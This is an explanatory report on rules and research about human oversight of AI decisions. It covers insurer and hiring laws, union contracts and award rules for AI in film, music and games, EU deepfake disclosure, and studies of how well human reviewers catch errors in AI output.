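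California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

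Other states word the rule differently. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a colleague or a computer. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The law still allows AI for administrative support, but a strict reading of "partly" might cover a doctor who reads an AI recommendation and agrees with it.

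These laws leave out many patients, because state insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers insured through their jobs. For the private plans in Medicare, the federal programme for older people, federal rules separately require a physician or other suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds.

### Two hundred applicants

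Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job. An AI system that its provider sells for this purpose summarises and ranks them, and a recruiter invites ten people to an interview. The software is the same in every row of the table, and only the recruiter's work or authority changes.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | California's privacy rules |
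|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the top ten without opening an application | Applies to the 190 people rejected | High-risk; a breach if the instructions require her to read applications | Apply |
| Reads the 30 highest-ranked applications and chooses ten | Applies to the 170 whom nobody read, probably not to the 30 | High-risk; same doubt about the 170 | Apply to the 170 |
| Reads all 200 with the ranking beside her, and departs from it when she disagrees | Probably does not apply | High-risk; she gives the oversight that the Act intends | Do not apply, if she understands the ranking |
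| Reads all 200, but her manager forbids her to change the top ten | Applies | High-risk; a breach, because she lacks authority | Apply |
| Makes her own list from all 200 before she looks at the ranking | Does not apply | High-risk | Do not apply |

The AI Act's classification of the tool never changes, because the provider built it to rank people. The company could get a different classification only by using different software, such as a program that files the CVs and leaves the ranking to her. If she uses a general-purpose chatbot instead, the company may be worse off. Under the European Commission's draft, a deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, and using a chatbot to sift CVs may well do that.

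The second row is probably the most common in practice, and it is easy to misjudge because the recruiter made a real choice among the 30. The software alone rejected the other 170. The company could argue that this automated rejection was necessary for a contract. The data protection authorities accepted that argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but a person could review 200 applications in twenty hours at six minutes each. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it, which would help this employer.

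The *SCHUFA* ruling matters if the ranking comes from a recruitment platform that scores applicants for many employers. If the recruiter simply invites the top ten, the platform's score determines who is invited, so the platform itself has probably made an automated decision and owes the applicants an explanation.

If the ranking is good, a recruiter may invite the same ten people whether she reads every application or none. The shortlist therefore can't show how involved she was, so the company needs records of which applications she opened, what she noted and where she moved somebody up or down. Whether she can notice the ranking's mistakes when she reads with it beside her is a separate question, and the legal tests mostly rest on the assumption that she can.

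Suppose an AI system reviews 200 requests for back surgery and recommends that an insurer approve 140 and deny 60. Under California's act, the insurer may let the software approve the 140, but its doctor must examine the 60 herself against each patient's history. This is an efficient use of her time, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient in pain. Physician laws don't cover hiring, and a recruiter cannot divide the work this way. If she has ten interviews to give, each applicant the software moves into the top ten pushes another one out.

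## Film, music and games: contracts, consent and award rules

The rules in film, music and games deal less with errors than with who does the work, who agreed to it and who gets paid. An actor can lose a job to a program, and having somebody check the program's work would not help her, because the work may be excellent. Unions, studios and award bodies wrote most of the rules, so most apply only to companies that signed a contract and people seeking an award.

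### Writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023), partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, an AI system cannot be a writer. A studio may give a writer AI-generated text, but it must tell her that the text is AI-generated and can't use it to reduce her credit or pay. She may use AI herself if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require her to.

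Writers' credits affect their residuals, the further payments they earn for as long as a company keeps showing their work. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) sets the base a streaming company uses to calculate residuals for a high-budget, hour-long drama at $30,398 for story and script together and $21,058 for the script alone. If a studio could treat a chatbot's outline as the story, it would cut the base by almost a third. Under the 2023 terms, the outline does not count as a story, so the writer can still earn the whole amount. The 2026 contract also now gives a writer with the script credit the full residual if no other writer has the story credit.

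The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps every AI protection from 2023, according to the Guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. Under its new AI clause, a company that sells a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask for a meeting about the licence and any payment to writers. The Guild can't veto the licence, and the clause doesn't guarantee writers any payment. The clause covers only licences to unaffiliated companies, so a studio that trains its own model on writers' scripts need not give this notice.

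Writers depend heavily on the studio's honesty, because a memo from a chatbot looks like a memo from an executive. The Guild can demand a meeting with each company at least twice a year about its current and planned use of AI, though the Guild may have to keep what it learns confidential. If a company breaks the contract, the Guild can take it to arbitration, where a private judge decides. The likely remedy is the credit and money the writer should have had, which is a weak deterrent if most violations stay hidden.

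### Actors and their digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a particular performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiated a new film and television agreement in 2026. More than 90 per cent of votes were in favour, though only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A producer generally needs an actor's consent to make a replica of her and to use it for new scenes. SAG-AFTRA's network television contract, for example, requires clear and conspicuous consent that the actor signs or initials separately, so a producer cannot bury it in a long contract. Under the 2023 film and television rules, a producer that uses the replica in her place pays her for the days she would have needed to act the scenes herself. The producer estimates the number of days and saves money if the estimate is low.

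The old rules were written for replicas made by scanning the actor, but software can now build a replica from the footage shot for the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that replicas made without a scan now get the same protection as those made with one. A producer that wants a scan must have a business reason it can state, but it need not give the reason unless asked.

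Another change limits how producers may alter scenes that the actor has already performed. They may use a replica to do this without asking her again, provided that they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a producer could rewrite the script after the shoot and claim that the replica's new lines were scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day she performed the scene.

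Producers can also use a replica to dub an actor into another language without her consent, but not in films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. Some actors have a replica of their own, which a producer can hire instead of making one. The price used to be negotiable with no minimum, but the producer now has to pay at least an actor's daily rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them.

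During a strike, producers may not use an actor's replica if they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Otherwise, producers could use replicas to do the work of striking actors. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same terms.

An actor can spot a breach more easily than a writer can, because she knows which scenes she played. The union can then take the producer to arbitration. But an actor may have much more trouble recognising a background figure built from her body, or learning who has copied her replica. The agreement therefore also requires producers to limit access to replicas and take reasonable steps to secure them.

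### Performers who do not exist

Some AI-generated performers copy nobody in particular. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an invented actress. The union contract calls such a performer a "Synthetic" if it gives the clear impression of being a human performer, is not recognisable as any identifiable performer, is not voiced by a human, and fills a role for which the producer hired no human performer. An invented face with a hired voice actor therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though nobody gets the on-screen job.

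A producer who wants to use a Synthetic in a human role must notify the union and bargain with it. Studios have agreed not to do this unless the Synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show this value over both a live performance and a replica of a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the union, told TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that this considerably narrows the cases in which a Synthetic would qualify, because replicas and Synthetics can do much the same things. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would have to explain why a stunt performer's replica, used with her consent and for pay, would not work.

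If the two sides cannot agree, the union may go to arbitration and ask for more than a human actor would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule. The union had been expected to make a simpler demand, that producers pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund for every Synthetic they used. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept it because their use of Synthetics was still hypothetical.

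According to TheWrap, the contract does not define "significant additional value". The obvious dispute will be over whether saving money counts. A producer may argue that a film was only possible because a Synthetic was cheap. The union can answer that the value must be to the film, and that a lower wage bill doesn't make a film better. The union's answer fits the wording more closely, but an arbitrator could decide otherwise.

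### Video games

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and approved a new agreement with the large game companies a year later. The agreement requires a company to tell performers how it wants to use a digital replica of them and to get their consent. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

The power to suspend is more useful in games than in most films because a game company may add characters and dialogue for years after release, and a voice replica lets it do so without calling anyone back to the studio. Motion-capture performers, whose movements animate a character that may look nothing like them, were an obstacle to agreement in the talks. The union objected that the companies' proposals would leave some of them unprotected. A rule that protected only recognisable faces and voices would not cover a performer the audience could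 not recognise. As in film, the union enforces the terms by bringing claims against the company.

### The Oscars and the Grammys

Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, which covered films from 2025, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. Voters had to decide for themselves how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

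For films released in 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) sets firmer rules for acting and writing. An acting role is eligible only if it is in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can ask for more information about how a film used AI and what people contributed. It has announced no routine inspections, so it will presumably ask when something looks odd or a rival complains. A film that cannot show who played a role is ineligible for that acting award but can still compete for others.

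*The Brutalist*, which used AI to modify actors' voices, and *Emilia Pérez*, which used voice cloning, caused arguments during the 2025 awards season (Binns and Thomas, 2026). The Academy's new wording would not clearly exclude either film. In both, a person performed the role and software changed the sound, but the Academy has not announced how much change is too much.

Under the Recording Academy's *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only human creators can win a Grammy, and a work with no human authorship is not eligible in any category. A work with some AI material is eligible if the human part is "meaningful and more than de minimis". The Academy defines *de minimis* as "so minor as to merit disregard". The human part must also be relevant to the category. If a songwriter writes a song and an AI voice sings it, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not for a performance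 award. If a person sings a song that a program wrote, it can compete for a performance award but not for a songwriting award.

The Recording Academy's AI rule resembles the American patent rules, under which a lawyer has to ask who conceived each claim. But it is easier to satisfy, because the human contribution need only be meaningful. In a songwriting category, good human-written lyrics to an AI-generated tune may be enough. The person responsible for the AI material gets no award for that part of the work. The Academy already had a similar rule for samples, the pieces of older recordings that musicians build into new ones. A song with a sample can win a songwriting award, but the writer of the sampled music does not share in it.

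Everyone who enters a recording certifies that the information is correct. The Recording Academy can demand more details from the entrant or the owner of the recording, disqualify the entry at its sole discretion, and revoke a Grammy already awarded. Dated drafts and studio project files are probably the best evidence, since they show who added what.

### Netflix's guidance for producers

Netflix wrote its guidance for the companies that make its programmes, and it applies to their subcontractors too, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. Partners have to disclose any intended use of AI. They then check five statements, which TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists:

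1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material that the production doesn't own.
2. The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
3. Where possible, the tool runs in a secure company environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and will not appear in the finished programme.
5. AI does not replace or generate performances, or work that a union contract covers, without consent.

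If the partner answers "no" or "unsure" to any statement on the list, it must ask Netflix before going on. Most of the list protects Netflix from lawsuits and leaks, and only the last statement is about the people whose work AI might replace.

Some uses of AI always need written approval, including generating main characters, key visual elements or fictional settings that are central to the story, according to Broadcast, a British trade magazine. Producers need explicit, documented consent to create a digital version of a real performer, and should be careful with changes to a performance's emotional tone, including altering an actor's lips to match new dialogue. Cartoon Brew reports that mood boards, concept sketches and incidental background items such as posters may need little oversight.

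Netflix depends on its partners to report their own use of AI. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator, notes in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that Netflix's guidance will be only as effective as its partners' compliance. A partner that hides its AI use presumably risks having to redo the scene at its own expense, and may lose the next commission.

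### Deep fakes in fiction

To protect viewers, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act also requires a deployer that makes a deep fake to disclose that the content was made or altered with AI. A deep fake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, the deployer only has to disclose that the work contains such material, in an appropriate way that does not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

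Human review removes the disclosure duty for news articles but not for deep fakes in films. Even if a director approves every frame, the film needs the disclosure because viewers could still mistake the deep fake for a recording of something real.

The Act also requires disclosure by the time of first exposure. A note in the opening credits meets this requirement more safely than one in the closing credits, which viewers reach after they have seen the scene. The word "evidently" will be harder to apply. A thriller is clearly fiction, but a documentary can contain both records and reconstructions. Viewers are unlikely to mistake an AI-generated battle of 1776 for archive film, because film cameras did not exist then. They could easily mistake a generated crowd in a documentary about the 1970 World Cup for real footage, so its producer would be unwise to rely on the lighter rule.

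Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides whether and how to use AI. Netflix makes that decision when it gives a partner written approval to use AI, so it may well be a deployer. The rules on foreign companies, enforcement and fines are the same as for unlabelled news articles.

### A ferry in a storm

In this invented example, an American studio bound by both union contracts makes a thriller for Netflix, and shooting starts in September 2027. In the last scene, a captain steers her ferry into a burning harbour and remembers her first voyage, thirty years earlier. The table shows which rules apply to each use of AI in the scene, assuming the 2026 award rules still hold.

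| Use of AI | Union contracts | Netflix | Awards | EU disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes an outline, and a writer turns it into a script | The studio must tell her; the outline cannot reduce her credit or pay | Ask first, because a union contract covers writing | Eligible if "human-authored"; the Academy has set no limit for an outline | None |
| Her younger self, a replica built from the film's own footage | Her signed consent, and pay for the days saved | Her documented consent and written approval | The flashback is doubtful; the rest of her role can compete | Yes, because it resembles a real person |
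| A steward with two lines, wholly synthetic in face and voice | Notice, bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" | Ask first | No acting award for the steward | Doubtful, because he resembles nobody in particular |
| The harbour of Trieste in flames | None, unless people appear in it | Written approval, because the setting is central to the story | Voters judge how much people contributed | Yes, because the place exists |
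| A Spanish dub in the actress's cloned voice | Her consent, because shooting began after 1 July 2027 | Her documented consent, and care with the tone | No obvious effect on her original performance | Yes, because the voice is hers |
| A closing song with an AI melody, and human lyrics and vocals | Neither contract covers composing | Check that the melody copies no existing song | Grammys possible for the lyricist and the singer, not for the melody | None, unless it imitates a real artist |

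The steward is the smallest part but causes the most work. To keep him, the studio must argue for about a month that he adds something neither an actor nor a replica could, and then perhaps pay damages. Hiring a person for a day would be easier, as the union presumably intended. The studio could also keep the invented face and hire a voice actor for the two lines. The steward would then apparently no longer be a Synthetic, so the union's strongest clause would not apply.

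The actress alone decides whether the studio can use her digital replica in the flashback. If she refuses, the studio can cast somebody younger. If she agrees, nobody can object on her behalf, and the union contract gives no say to the younger actress who could have played the part.

The AI-generated burning harbour needs approval and a disclosure, but no union contract gives a say to the visual effects artists who might otherwise have made it. SAG-AFTRA and the WGA bargain for their own members, and Netflix asks whether a use of AI affects performances or union-covered work. Artists without a union contract have to rely on Netflix's general approval process, which was not designed to protect their jobs.

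### Objections from producers

According to Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026), Netflix told shareholders that it had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles in 2026, mostly in post-production. Its documentary series *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of material that its makers finished with AI. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said these scenes took half the time and half the money of any other method, according to bzh.life's *Цього року Netflix застосував генеративний ШІ майже у 300 фільмах та серіалах* (2026). Netflix adds that some productions would otherwise have had to give up important shots. If so, rules that make AI slow or expensive could lead productions to drop scenes without saving any jobs.

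This is a good argument for battles, crowds and wide shots that nobody could have afforded, which the contracts mostly leave alone, but a poor one for the steward, because the producer could easily have paid someone to play him. It is also weaker than it appears when applied to the effects artists, because if a scene takes half as long, some of them have less to do unless the studio makes more scenes. Sarandos says that people still make the films and that AI helps them work more efficiently, but that could still mean fewer people working on each film.

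Producers also object to fixed rules for a technology they have hardly used. The undefined phrase in the actors' contract is a concession to them. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that it lets both sides settle questions on real projects and write firmer terms in the next contract. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty deters studios, since they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. He is probably right, but it also deters a producer with a good reason, who faces the same delay and risk.

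### Objections from artists who use AI

Some artists reject the idea that a machine's part belongs to nobody. A musician might generate two hundred melodies, keep one, change half its notes and build a song around it. She chose and shaped the tune, much as a photographer chooses and frames a view she did not create. Under the Grammy rules she may qualify, because her changes could be "meaningful". If she only picked the best of the two hundred, she probably would not qualify for the melody. The Recording Academy can reply that a songwriting prize rewards writing and that listening well is a different skill. That is a reasonable choice for a prize, and it does not stop her from releasing the song or earning money from it.

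The Oscar rule is harder on a director who makes a film alone with synthetic actors because she can't afford real ones. Her film can't win an acting award or, if a program wrote the script, a writing award. She can still compete in other categories, where voters will weigh how much of the film is her own work. Binns and Thomas note that most mainstream films already use AI somewhere and that the new rules won't stop this. The big studios she competes with may have used the same tools for everything except the acting and the script.

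Artists who disclose their use of AI may do worse than those who keep quiet. The risk of exposure is much higher in film than in music. A studio that invents an actor has to hide it from the casting department, the crew and the union, and any of them may talk. A songwriter who works alone with a music generator may be the only person who knows where the melody came from. The Recording Academy can ask for her drafts, but only if something makes it suspicious, and by then she may have had time to fabricate them.

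## How well people catch errors in AI output

Most review requirements are based on the assumption that reviewers will find errors. Researchers can test this by giving people AI output with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. The results vary widely by task, and people catch a smaller share of mistakes when they are rare or hard to see.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a laboratory study, forty clinicians from twenty hospitals judged from MRI scans of 200 knees whether a ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen. Half the group started with the AI. The researchers had shown everyone examples of the system's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

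Clinicians using the AI made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5 per cent), the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without the AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. Bauer cites this result as a failure that the EU AI Act's rule on automation bias anticipates but cannot prevent.

The clinicians made few errors when working with the AI, and automation bias accounted for nearly half of them, partly because the AI had helped to remove so many others. The clinicians were wrong in 12.8 per cent of readings when working alone and 3.6 per cent when working with the AI. The AI alone was wrong in 9.1 per cent.

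In the study, the AI was wrong in about 730 readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of them. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer about one time in four. When the AI was right, they did so fewer than one time in 200, so ordinary inconsistency can't explain the difference.

The researchers interviewed twenty of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they rely too much on AI will probably hear that they do not.

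*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more recent trial, of an AI system for lung samples, in which pathologists did better. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist did harm by adopting a wrong answer. That is 10% of the AI's errors, compared with about 18% in the knee study (132 of about 730). The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that doctors are becoming more careful.

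### Are people and AI better together?

The knee study is unusual because the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks, such as quizzes and diagnoses, could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

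The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options and the teams scored 0.27 below the better of the two. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. This gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, however.

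Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The team beat both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers will become less useful on any task where AI overtakes them, even if they try as hard as before.

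All these experiments are older than the AI models now in use, but trials with language models have found something similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later one, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term task measures rather than patient outcomes.

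Human review can still be useful despite these results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the system than either the person or the system would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for the third, which is the most demanding. Where the law forbids a machine to decide alone, the relevant comparison is with people working without AI, and the human-AI teams clearly outperformed them.

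### Which errors people miss

Much of the office work that rules now require people to review consists of figures and text, not scans. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people on a task closer to an analyst's. Participants saw tables from company reports next to a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included mistakes that real language models make.

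Participants caught 82 per cent of errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke a definition, which looked the most plausible, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct figure that they could recognise as correct only if they knew that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. The participants were online workers, and accountants would presumably know the definitions better.

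Half of the participants could win a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. People who distrusted AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards than those who saw three right ones.

Law students report the opposite in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 undergraduates. Those who had repeatedly met invented cases rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. Students who check more will also find more fakes, so the difference doesn't show that experience teaches lawyers to check. The students were also rating themselves, and the knee study showed that people are poor judges of their own vigilance.

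Some effects of AI would be hard for any reviewer to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions in people's texts and the opinions they held themselves. A writer who reviews such a text will find that it matches her changed opinions.

### The arithmetic of review

How much a reviewer achieves depends on how many errors there are to find:

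remaining errors = items × AI error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each of 1,000 items, or 100 hours in all. The table compares a weaker AI system with a better one. The last two rows assume that the reviewer also introduces an error into one in every 200 correct items.

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors before review | 50 | 5 |
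| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 1.5 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 3.5 |
| Hours of review per error caught | 3.3 | 67 |
| Errors that the reviewer adds | about 5 | about 5 |
| Total errors after review | about 25 | about 8.5 |

The better system produces a tenth of the errors, but each one takes twenty times as long to catch. If the reviewer still found 60 per cent of the errors, that increase would be half as large. The better system's work contains about 8.5 errors after review, up from five before it.

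The numbers in the table are invented, but there is evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share as the proportion rose. Researchers have found the same tendency in radiology and airport baggage screening. The students were not reviewing AI output, and an error rate of 0.5 per cent is much lower than one in ten, so the 30 per cent detection rate for the better system is a guess, though a reasonable one.

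When the AI was right, clinicians in the knee study ended up with a wrong diagnosis in roughly 0.7 per cent of readings. If they kept that rate and went on catching two-thirds of the AI's errors, their review would reduce errors overall only when the AI was wrong more than about 1 per cent of the time. That threshold is specific to clinicians reading knee scans. A reviewer who can look up every fact she wants to change should change far fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

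Whether review is worth the time also depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every draft then saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are defective, since 27 minutes is 4.5 per cent of ten hours. In the table, reviewing the better system's work is worthwhile only if a missed error does harm equivalent to losing more than 67 hours, even if the reviewer never spoils correct work. By that standard, it is worth reviewing a drug dose but not a date in a newsletter.

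### A second reviewer

The obvious remedy is to add another reviewer. If two people each find 60 per cent of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 40 per cent of 40 per cent, or 16 per cent. Of the weaker system's 50 errors, 8 would remain, compared with 20 after a single reviewer.

Reviewers with the same training, however, tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each reviewer finds 28 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, which is still 60 per cent. Together they find almost all the easy errors but only about 4 of the hard ones, leaving about 16. The second reviewer removes about 4 errors in another 100 hours of work.

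It also matters how an organisation combines the reviewers' judgements. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than one student did. If each reviewer finds an error with probability *p* and the misses are unrelated, a majority of three finds it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three reviewers who each find 30 per cent of the errors would catch only about 22 per cent by majority vote. If any one of them could stop an item, they would catch about 66 per cent, though they would also stop more items that were correct.

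Different kinds of reviewer help more than several of the same kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93 because they missed partly different errors. Litvak had created all seven of the errors they missed by deleting information from the papers. A person looking for missing information might have complemented the AI systems well, but Litvak did not test people.

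### Measuring detection with planted errors

An organisation can run the same kind of test on its own staff. It takes work it knows is correct, inserts mistakes of the kinds its AI system makes, and mixes the result with ordinary work. The reviewers don't know which items are part of the test. Afterwards the organisation counts how many planted errors the reviewers found and removes the rest before anyone publishes the work.

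Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 48 to 85 per cent, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Of the weaker system's 50 errors, between 7 and 26 could therefore remain after her review. If she found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60 and 78 per cent.

In a test of how well people catch errors, the kinds of error matter as much as the number. Beck's participants would have scored about 82 per cent on a test containing only wrong digits and 31 per cent on one containing only broken definitions. A test full of obvious mistakes will overstate people's ability to catch errors. An organisation should therefore plant errors like those it has found in real work and report the detection rate for each kind. Such a test will not include errors that nobody has noticed.

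The test can also change what it measures. If the AI gets one item in 200 wrong and the organisation plants twenty errors in a batch of 200, the reviewer meets errors about twenty times as often as usual. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so her score will probably be higher than in an ordinary week. Spreading the planted errors over several months reduces this problem but takes longer.

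The organisation also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every item would find every error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both errors found and false alarms for an AI tool that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. The tool found 60 per cent of 90 planted errors. Researchers examined 316 problems it had flagged in real papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The AI model GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was only 55 per cent. If both figures cover the same excerpts, only about 41 per cent of its flags were correct, so a lawyer who used it would catch most of the bad citations, but more than half of the citations it flagged for her would be good.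 The test does not show how many fake cases a practising lawyer would find unaided.

AI tools differ so much in how many errors they find that buying one without testing it is risky. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that, in a test on astrophysics papers, the best tool found about 71 per cent of the planted errors, another found 41 per cent, and two found no more than 2.3 per cent.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

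Planted errors show how much a reviewer finds, but not why she misses the rest. A framework by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and others, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain and build on, states that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what happens. A recruiter whose manager forbids her to alter the shortlist has none.
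- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a problem and to see what to do about it. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim cannot know this.
- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own conduct, which an exhausted or drunk reviewer is not.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly, unlike a partner who only wants the report to go out before the weekend.

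The conditions are useful for identifying sham review, because a review that fails any one of them counts as a sham. The remedy depends on which condition fails, so training will not help the recruiter and more authority will not help the doctor.

The four conditions are less useful for predicting how many errors someone will find. The clinicians in the knee study seem to have met all of them: they were free to overrule the AI, they knew how to read the scans and, as far as anyone could tell, they were sober and willing. Yet when the AI was wrong, they gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one about a quarter of the time. A defender of the framework could argue that they lacked epistemic access to those particular scans, even though they had diagnosed the same scans correctly on their own. But if knowledge can fail in this way, the only way to establish that a reviewer has it is to see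 whether she finds the errors.

Intentions may also depend on the work. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people with expertise in computer science and psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues recorded how participants felt but did not measure how many errors they found. Still, a reviewer who finds the job pointless is unlikely to keep doing it well.

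### What helps people find more

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the better-supported remedies, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that it reduces over-reliance. It would have forced the knee clinicians to notice each time they were about to abandon their own diagnosis. But the person does the whole task, so the AI saves no labour, which may be acceptable for 200 job applications but not for two million invoices.

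Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors, although they are a popular remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's reasons, or its confidence, made no significant difference on average. In one of the medical experiments in *AI Consilium*, clinicians received systematically biased advice, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm. A plausible reason for the mixed results, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out afresh. Otherwise, it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A link to the source helps a reviewer far more than a fluent paragraph about why the claim is true.

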